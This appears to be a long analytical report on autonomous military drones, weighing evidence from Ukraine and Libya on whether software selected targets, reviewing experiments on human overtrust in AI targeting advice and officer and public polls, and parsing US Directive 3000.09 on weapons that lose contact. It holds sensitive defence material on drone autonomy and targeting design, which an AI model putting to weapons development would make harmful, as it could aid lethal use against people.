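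On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the marketplace. One had colourful markings on its wings, which he said let the drones recognise each other. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes attacks on markets to a drone that selects targets without communications.

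However, the drones that Ukrainian military intelligence took apart could communicate. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a two-way link over the mobile phone network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. UNITED24 Media reports that a pilot can fly the V2U manually over this link, so a person watching the video could have picked the market. DroneXL, citing the Times report, says that on some V2U flights a human chose the target and the software handled only the last stretch. According to SMG Conferences, the intelligence agency's database lists automatic targeting only as "possible".

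The V2U may well exist in more than one version, since Beskrestnov has reported some without antennas. It is also unclear what the developers trained it to attack. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy to recognise because they look distinctive. Civilian cars carrying soldiers are much harder to identify as targets, unless the software detects people in uniform getting in.

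For the market attack, at least, investigators could check whether a pilot was in control without relying on wreckage. A SIM card that carries live video leaves records at the phone company. The company is Ukrainian, so investigators could ask it whether data was flowing while the seven drones circled. Heavy traffic up to the dive would suggest a pilot, while no traffic would make a pilot much less likely, though the drones might have had another radio.

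### What wreckage can show

Wreckage shows what a drone was able to do more readily than who chose its target, because the same parts serve several designs.

| Design | Control antenna | Onboard computer | Software that recognises types of object | Who picks the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to stored coordinates by comparing terrain images | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | People, before launch |
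| Follows a target after an operator locks on | Needed | Needed | Optional | The operator, in flight |
| Searches an area for certain types of object | Not needed | Needed | Needed | The software |

All three designs use a computer, so finding one in a drone does little to show which design it is. DroneXL describes the V2U using a Jetson computer to match camera pictures to stored terrain when satellite navigation is jammed. A drone could navigate this way all the way to fixed coordinates, although the same article argues that a drone flying to preprogrammed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. Drones also commonly use computers to lock on to targets. BlackSeaNews reports Beskrestnov's description of a modified Russian Geran drone that recognises and locks on to targets, so that it can complete the attack if it loses contact with its operator.

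If a drone has no antenna, an operator can't have locked it onto a target by radio, because the operator needs video to choose the target. An operator could have used a fibre-optic cable instead, but its spool should turn up in the wreckage. The drone could also have flown to stored coordinates. This is less likely if it carries software that recognises propane tanks, but an operator's lock-on might use such software too.

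The two findings are much stronger evidence together than separately, because a drone that has no means of contact and runs software that steers towards propane tanks has probably picked a tank by itself. But both findings have to come from the same aircraft, or at least the same version, so it matters which Molniya the readable memory came from. The Ukrainians report that none of the drones in question had antennas, so both findings probably apply to the drones in Zaporizhzhia, which makes this the best-supported of the cases.

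The readable code is better evidence of what the programmers had prepared the hardware to do than of what the hardware was doing, though DroneXL calls it proof of what the hardware was doing. Developers could have installed the recognition software and left it switched off, or had it record what it identified while the drone flew to fixed coordinates. Someone could also have loaded a picture of one particular tank before launch, in which case a person selected the target and the software only looked for a match.

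### Kokhanovsky's account of a Ukrainian trial

The main Ukrainian case has testimony but no public wreckage to support it. Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a trial held about two years earlier. The magazine published its article on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which uses the magazine's headline.

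According to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front and then began to search for targets and attack them. The developers called this "Terminator" mode. Piloted drones flew in afterwards to check the results. Kokhanovsky said they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). He described the trial as a one-off that nobody had extended.

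Accounts differ on whether the drones ever had a link to their operator. Kokhanovsky said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video, while InternetUA reported that the drones lost contact with their operator once they entered the area. In both accounts, the people who launched the drones planned for them to be out of contact, and the drones started searching because they had reached a particular place. People have more control over such drones than over ones that start searching whenever their link fails, because they can choose where the search begins instead of leaving that largely to enemy jamming.

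The zone was nearly the only limit Kokhanovsky mentioned on what the drones could attack. He said everything they found there would be dead. Taken literally, this would include medics, wounded soldiers and any civilians who had stayed behind. He was probably exaggerating, since the software must have been looking for something in particular, but the reports don't specify what.

Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware, so his account could embarrass his own side, which is some reason to believe him. But he also sells drones, and a story about deadly autonomous ones is useful publicity for the battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that Small Wars Journal (2026) reports he is building, which will need humans only at the last step. He says he has first-hand information about the trial, but he wasn't there, and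 PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company took no part in it.

The date is also a little odd. Two years before June 2026 was mid-2024, when Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. But Kokhanovsky said the trial took place during counter-offensive operations, and Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. He may have meant a local counter-attack, or he may have got the date wrong by a year.

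Even if the trial happened as he described it, it is hard to tell what caused the deaths. The area around Bakhmut saw some of the heaviest fighting of the war, and a drone that arrives later can record bodies and a burnt truck but not what hit them. Artillery or a piloted drone could have been responsible. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would help a great deal, but none has appeared in these reports. The result also accounts for only about three of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that nobody checked.

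InternetUA, drawing on a report by Ars Technica, adds the caution "if true" and cites a Ukrainian commander who said his drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. The commander's statement doesn't contradict Kokhanovsky, because another unit may have run the trial. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, later said publicly that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of August, there were no reports of deaths from those attacks.

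### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Similar headlines had appeared in 2021, when a UN panel of experts reported on the arms embargo against Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. According to the panel, their users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time.

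The panel did not identify anyone killed in an attack where a Kargu-2 chose the target, and its key sentence covered several kinds of weapon. An operator can also fly a Kargu-2 manually, and the panel published no flight records showing which mode the drones were in. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target without an operator's command. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and its advertising had stressed the drone's autonomy.

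The panel was investigating whether weapons had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, so it did not need to determine who had picked the targets. Its report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but does not establish whether the drone attacked autonomously.

### The cases compared

| Case | Link | Who selected the target | Victims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Apparently none from launch | An operator chose the station or its area; software probably chose the object there | Three civilians, whom the software apparently did not target | Fairly strong: wreckage, readable code and radio silence, though the code may come from other drones |
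| Molniya without an antenna, reported July 2026 | Apparently none from launch | Unknown; stored coordinates would also fit | None reported | One adviser's statement, with a photograph |
| V2U at Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Mobile phone link on the captured drones | Unknown; a pilot could have done it | People at a market; no count given | Good on the hardware, weak on the attack |
| Ukrainian trial, about 2024 | None during the search, by design | Software, within an area people chose | "A couple" of soldiers, if the drones killed them | Second-hand testimony from one man |
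| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown; the panel described weapons that needed none | Unknown | None linked to an autonomous attack | Good on the drone's presence, weak on its mode |

Software has quite likely selected targets in this war, and the main evidence is the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. It is much less certain that software has ever selected a person who then died.

### Logs that would settle a case

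A record kept by the drone's own computer could answer most of these questions. Investigators would need four things from it, all with times attached:

- the mission file that people loaded before launch, with the destination, the permitted area and the types of object the drone could attack
- the last command the drone received and the last picture it sent
- every object the software detected, with its confidence and the camera image
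- the event that started the attack, which could be an operator's command or a score that passed a threshold

Suppose the log of a Molniya contained the coordinates of one petrol station and no commands after launch, and the software had detected two tanks and a van and steered for the nearer tank. In that case, a person would have chosen the station, but the software would have chosen the tank. If an operator had instead locked on to the target 40 seconds before impact, the attack would be ordinary terminal guidance, even if the drone's computer was sophisticated. If a drone lost its link on the way, investigators would compare the time of the last command with the time the target was selected.

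Such records may already exist. According to Tu.no, the unencrypted computers held images and maps the drones had made in flight, whereas Meduza describes terrain images loaded before the flight. If Tu.no is right, Ukraine has a partial record of the flight. Outside specialists could copy the memory and compare it with Ukrainian recordings of radio signals from the same night. Their analysis would also answer the objection that all the evidence about the code comes from one of the warring sides.

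Captured drones are a limited source of evidence, because the best records survive in those that fail to explode, and Russia can start encrypting the memory at any time. There may also soon be too many attacks to examine. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands will be operating within a few years. Designers could make each drone transmit its log just before impact, but it would need a transmitter, which the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia did not appear to have.

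## Studies of operators, officers and the public

If an armed vehicle is likely to lose its link, people have to decide about attacks earlier, either before launch or while the video still works. Researchers have run recent experiments on how people handle a computer's advice about targets, and have surveyed officers and the public about how much supervision a weapon needs. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether people trust machines too much, probably because some participants could check the advice and others could not.

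### When people cannot check the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 university students, and then 423 American adults online, play the operator of an armed drone. Each of the 12 rounds went like this:

1. Eight aerial pictures flashed past, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians.
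2. One picture came back without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot gave its opinion. It contradicted the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.
4. The participant answered again, and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
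| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Reversals lowered accuracy so much because participants' first answers were usually right and the robot disagreed at random, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to kill when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though it agreed at random.

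Switching to the robot's answer was reasonable given what the participants believed. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a participant expects to be right 65% of the time and the robot 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the robot should be right 68% of the time. The participants' mistake was overestimating the robot's accuracy, and they could not correct it because nobody told them how their earlier rounds had turned out. Drone crews also lack this feedback when they lose their video before impact.

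The robot had warned everyone that it could make mistakes, but the warning apparently had little effect. People resisted the robot more when their first answer was right, and when they had first identified civilians.

The task tested memory for symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to resemble military targeting. None of the results come from trained operators, and few armies would buy a system that gives random advice. The experiment shows that people can defer heavily to bad advice when they are unsure, but the 58% and 67% are not estimates of error rates for drone crews.

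### When people can see for themselves

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had ten seconds or less to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

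These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The 45% probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI, and had no reason to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can have left out very few.

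Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but the study can't show this because the cadets were volunteers and the public had answered three years earlier.

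Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. A commander who hears that a drone passed an official trial may likewise trust it more, even if the trial involved no civilian vehicles.

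Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024. The trainees watched 20-second clips through the sight of a simulated remote gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of recognition software. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

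The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. In one set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 70% of the time on average. For correct labels, the margin of error allows an accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 78%.

What the person carried mattered far more. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees in that set chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the person had a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, so a human in the loop who ignores the software is not necessarily a safeguard.

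In the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

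Soldiers' preference for human sources is good evidence that they don't automatically approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that they can spot bad targets. An army could use detailed explanations to get more strikes approved without making the approvals more accurate.

People may also accept a machine's facts without trusting its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, even when they agreed with its suggestion. One called it "useful for intel" but did not much trust its advice. Doubts about a robot's moral understanding offer little protection against errors in the information it supplies.

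The results may differ because the Australian trainees could see the person in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the groups also differed in training. Warnings alone can't explain the difference, since both groups heard that the machine could be wrong.

### Approval in advance and regained contact

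A pilot who locks a drone onto a visible truck is in roughly the same position as the West Point cadets. But an officer who gives approval before launch to attack any tank in a valley can't inspect the tanks, and has to judge the recognition software, the area and how long the approval should last. None of these experiments tests that kind of judgement.

An approval becomes less reliable with time, even if it was sound when given. Suppose a pilot is 95% sure of a target, and every ten minutes there is a 5% chance that it stops being a lawful one, perhaps because its crew surrenders. The probability that the approval still holds is 90% after ten minutes and 81% after half an hour. In the earlier scoring example, an attack needed a probability of about 90%, so the approval would no longer be enough soon after the first ten minutes.

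Operators who regain contact with a vehicle have to work out where it is, whether it has already attacked, and whether the object on the screen is the one they approved. In about one round in nine, Kahn and colleagues told participants that their team could not reach them. But those participants gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment did not test what happens when contact returns.

In a suitable test, researchers would show people video of a truck, cut the video for two or ten minutes, and bring it back with a bus in the truck's place. They could then measure how many people aborted the attack and how quickly. Speed matters because the link may return only shortly before impact. If it returns ten seconds before impact and the operator needs fifteen seconds to understand the scene, the operator can't make an informed decision in time, even though the abort button works. A drone that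 can circle could be set to do so until the operator confirms the target again.

### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were mostly experienced officers, from the group that will supply the services' future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an experiment in which officers read about AI used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. They rated their trust and support from one to five. A baseline group read a version without these details.

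Trust fell most, by 18.8% against the baseline, for strategic decisions under machine oversight, compared with 10.5% under human oversight. Of the four cases, battlefield decisions under machine oversight are the closest to a weapon operating without communications. Support there was about 6.5% above the baseline and significantly higher than trust. So some officers would back the use of a weapon they doubt will work as expected, which is worrying if their approval before launch is the last human check.

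*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second experiment from the same month, which drew nearly 100 usable responses, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology during a large war. Nine features varied at random between versions, including purpose, precision, autonomy and civilian deaths.

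On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers gave systems that shared control with people 0.68 on average and fully autonomous systems 0.59, which still leans slightly towards trust. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Civilian deaths affected trust much more than autonomy did. The highest level of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control.

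One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strikes with no human to hold accountable. A detector that finds 95% of targets can still be wrong in half its alerts, as the earlier example showed, so an officer would need to ask what the 95% measures.

Modern War Institute also describes a follow-up survey of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. The survey measured attitudes and gave the cadets no targets to identify, so it doesn't show whether they would follow bad advice more often. Neither group is a representative sample of the US military.

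The nine features did not include whether a person had approved the attack before the weapon lost contact. An officer who distrusts "full autonomy" might accept a drone that finishes an attack on a target someone has already picked.

### What the polls ask

Polls of the public have the same gap. The best-known cross-national figure dates from December 2018, when the polling company Ipsos found that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

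The research firm Morning Consult ran two American polls in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) announced the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

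| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 26 countries, December 2018 | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | 61% opposed |
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults, February 2026 | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% for research without deployment, 21% for deployment |
| ARI | 2,200 US adults, March 2026 | Requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill | 73% yes (53% "definitely"), 12% no |

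Suppose an officer approves attacks on any tank in a valley at six in the morning. A drone loses its link at seven, finds a tank at eight and destroys it. This literally meets the condition in ARI's question, because a human approved lethal force before the system killed. Yet the drone also selected and attacked the tank without human intervention, which most people in the Ipsos poll opposed. Many who answered "definitely" to ARI probably imagined an operator looking at the target, but the question didn't include that condition. A government therefore can't infer from the 73% whether the public would accept approval given hours earlier.

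Opinions may also be loosely held. In its February poll, ITIF found that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and people who have not thought much about a subject tend to answer differently depending on how the question is worded.

Lone Star's *The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"* gives more recent results from the company's own polling in the United States, Britain and Germany. It reports that Americans were the most sceptical of military computer control in 2024. German opinion turned from sceptical in 2023 to positive on balance in 2024, possibly because of the war in Ukraine. If views can change that much in a year, the Ipsos figure is a poor guide to opinion now.

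Lone Star's respondents accepted computer control without human oversight more readily for self-defence than for other uses, and overwhelmingly rejected AI targeting without human intervention. Both findings apply to an armed robot holding a crossroads without a communications link, because it has to select a person as a target to defend itself.

Pollsters could get a clearer answer by describing the same attack to everyone and changing only the approval. One group would read that an operator approved that tank as a target a minute before the link failed, another that an officer approved all tanks in the area before launch, and a third that nobody approved any target. The difference between the first two groups' answers would show how much the public minds approval in advance.

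## National rules for weapons that lose contact

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's rules on autonomy in weapons, included a sentence about link loss in semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. It required designers to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The department left this sentence out when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

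An official quoted by Army Recognition called the 2023 edition a clarification, not a major change. For link loss, that is true only if other provisions have the same effect.

### What the 2012 sentence did

The sentence only let a drone finish attacking a target that an operator had already selected, and it did not apply to autonomous weapons.

The 2012 edition's rule on lost contact set a default rather than a ban. Weapons were to leave new targets alone unless three senior officials had agreed otherwise. The rule appeared in a list of weapons that could skip a special review by those officials, and the next paragraph required the review for any weapon outside the list. A programme that wanted its drones to hunt for new targets under jamming could therefore ask for approval.

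### The definition and the senior review

The 2023 edition sets much the same default through its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that obeys its operator while the link works but picks its own targets when the link fails doesn't meet this definition, so it is an autonomous weapon. The edition also exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in the line-by-line commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that this condition is new.

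The weapon then needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. A software update that let an approved drone select targets after link loss would presumably require one. But no item on the officials' checklist specifically covers what the weapon does when its link fails.

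The definition also depends on the word "intended". If a fault makes a drone lose the record of its operator's chosen target when the signal drops, and it locks on to the nearest lorry, the drone still meets the definition of semi-autonomous because nobody intended this. The 2012 sentence covered the case directly, because it was about what the design allowed. The 2023 edition relies on a general duty to minimise failures and their consequences. Jamming counts as a cause of failure, but the glossary states that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

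The older wording gave testers an obvious pass mark. They could cut the link, put a vehicle that no operator had selected in front of the drone, and see whether the drone attacked. The 2023 edition requires tests against realistic countermeasures, which should include jamming, but someone has to think of testing whether a jammed drone attacks unselected targets.

### Why a model of tank is not a target group

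The directive doesn't give a reason for excluding a model of tank from its "specific target groups". The reason is probably that a particular formation is in a known place, so the person choosing it can check it against a picture or a scout's report, while tanks of one model may be in many places. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a drone sent to attack T-72s might find a Russian one, a Ukrainian one, or a wreck with medics beside it. Software, rather than a person, would then have to select the target.

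Both editions blur this line by counting certain homing munitions as semi-autonomous. These lock on after launch, and crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. How well this works depends on how long the targets have to move before then. A tank column moving at 30 km/h covers one kilometre in two minutes and ten in twenty, so the area it could be in is 100 times as large after twenty minutes as after two. A tank that the seeker finds there may well not be one of those selected.

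The scattered tank formation described earlier raises the same difficulty. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should state how tightly bounded a group must be, partly because it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack. One way to do this would be to limit how old the last sighting can be. This would be easy to enforce without a link, because a vehicle's computer can check a clock.

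### The duty to stop or ask

Both editions require a weapon to finish its attacks within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 edition also requires attacks to stay within the intended geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. He also notes that the standard of proof is softer, since testing and training previously had to "ensure" this behaviour and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" in it.

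A vehicle that has lost its link can't get instructions from an operator, so it must stop once it passes a limit. Losing the link doesn't by itself require it to stop. Suppose an approved autonomous drone may attack tanks in one valley between six and nine in the morning, and jamming cuts its link at seven. This provision doesn't stop it from attacking a tank at eight, but it must hold its fire after nine.

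A commander could make a working link one of the operational constraints. The drone would then have to stop attacking at seven, much as the 2012 sentence required of semi-autonomous weapons. The wording allows this but doesn't require it, and an army that buys autonomous drones to operate under jamming is unlikely to impose that constraint.

It is also unclear what counts as ending an engagement, and the glossary doesn't define the term. A circling drone can fly away, but a one-way drone two seconds from impact may only be able to miss its target.

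| After link loss, the vehicle... | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| finishes attacking a tank that an operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| selects a new tank, as its designers intended | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
| selects a new tank because of a fault | Breaks an explicit design rule | Is a failure that designers must make unlikely |
| has approval to select tanks and finds one within its limits | Allowed | Allowed |
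| has the same approval but has left its permitted area | No explicit rule on area | Must stop, since it can't ask |
| fires at a drone attacking an unmanned vehicle | Needs senior approval | Exempt from senior review if it counts as supervised |

The law of armed conflict applies to every case in the table. The other provisions replace most of what the 2012 sentence did about planned behaviour, but less of what it did about faults. The rules did become looser for the case in the last row.

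### Supervised weapons with nobody watching

The 2012 edition let supervised autonomous weapons skip the senior review only when they defended bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 edition also exempts weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, if an operator supervises the weapons and they select only "materiel targets" (equipment, not people). Scharre notes that the new exemption, unlike the older one, isn't limited to "time-critical or saturation attacks".

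Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". A drone in enemy territory is nearly always under some threat, so almost any weapon on it could be called defensive. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon, which could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them, although tanks usually have people inside.

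The exemption applies only to supervised weapons, but the directive doesn't directly specify whether a weapon still counts as supervised after its link fails. Its definition covers a weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements". If only design matters, a jammed weapon still counts as supervised even though nobody can stop it. Breaking Defense interprets the rules on networked defence of crewed bases this way, so that a weapon may still fire when the network is down and nobody is on site.

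But the definition of an operator-supervised weapon also requires that operators can intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and jamming is a listed cause of failure. Together, these passages suggest that a weapon nobody can stop under jamming does not count as operator-supervised. To qualify, it would need to have a second communications link, have a person nearby, or hold fire when jammed.

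I find this second reading more convincing because it gives meaning to words that would otherwise have no effect. Its weakness is that operators only have to be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a programme office could argue that a few shots at incoming drones would never do that much damage.

Suppose an operator on shore is supervising an armed, unmanned supply boat when jamming cuts the link and a small, fast boat approaches. The navy may lose its supply boat if the gun holds fire, but firing may kill a fishing crew whom the operator would have recognised. Both outcomes are possible even with a weapon that targets only equipment, and under the looser reading no senior official would have had to consider them before the boat entered service.

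The directive also forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval, a duty that may matter more than the label. A commander who sends the supply boat into an area where jamming is certain knows that nobody will be supervising the gun, so it would be hard to argue that this was still supervised use.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 edition, three senior officials made the request, and the waiver couldn't remove the legal review. The 2023 edition lets any one of four officials request a waiver, and it no longer explicitly excludes the legal review from what can be waived.

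The waiver probably removes less than it seems to. A weapon with a waiver must still respect its limits, including the requirement to stop or request human input, and a separate paragraph of the 2023 edition still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. But the three most senior reviewers don't have to check that either requirement has been met.

The directive doesn't define urgent need or say how long a waiver lasts. The need will probably be most urgent in a war with heavy jamming, when vehicles lose contact most often and the reviewers' questions about their behaviour would be most useful. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

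Congress has enacted a section on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section amends the previous year's act to cover legal reviews when the department approves and deploys lethal autonomous weapons.

### No rule requires a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that many people, including some senior defence leaders, wrongly say the directive requires a human in the loop. It never mentions one, and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He adds that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

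Horowitz argues that people can exercise the required judgement before launch. He imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications don't work. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but Horowitz points out that this is already true of radar-guided missiles.

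The comparison is persuasive for a weapon that flies for a minute or two through airspace where nearly everything is military. It gets weaker as the flight gets longer and the surroundings get more crowded. Horowitz partly accepts this, calling an unmanned aircraft that hunts enemy bombers on its own a harder case than the missile. He thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission. But these are his judgements about sensible practice, and the directive sets no maximum time between a person's decision and the attack.

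Officials still describe the policy differently from Horowitz. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's wording supports Horowitz, as does the Congressional Research Service (2026), which explains that a person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate autonomously.

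The official may have meant that a person authorises every mission, which is compatible with Horowitz's view. But a member of the public reading the statement would probably imagine someone watching the weapon on a screen, which nobody can do after the link is lost.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This is compatible with Horowitz's account, because a weapon that lacks approval now can still be eligible for it later.

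### The overdue update

These disagreements became political in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that after Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology. A contract that forbids fully autonomous weapons is hard to apply if nobody agrees on what "fully autonomous" means. For example, it might or might not forbid a drone that finishes an operator's attack after losing its link.

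On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new edition appears to have come out by early December, although the department could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 edition is the latest public text.

The memorandum could make a new edition stricter or looser on link loss. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment. But it requires AI systems to be "controllable" by design, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. Nobody can do either while a vehicle is out of contact. Drafters who read the definition strictly would have to restore something like the 2012 sentence, but they could instead decide that a system is controllable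 if people can control it whenever the link works.

Outside experts disagree about how much to change the existing definitions. Just Security calls for clearer examples within them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a broader definition that treats the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. That would cover software that recommends targets long before launch. However, it wouldn't settle what a drone should do after jamming, which also needs a rule about behaviour.

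### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for unmanned systems on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to combine buying drones with using them, so that units can adapt quickly. Each military service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

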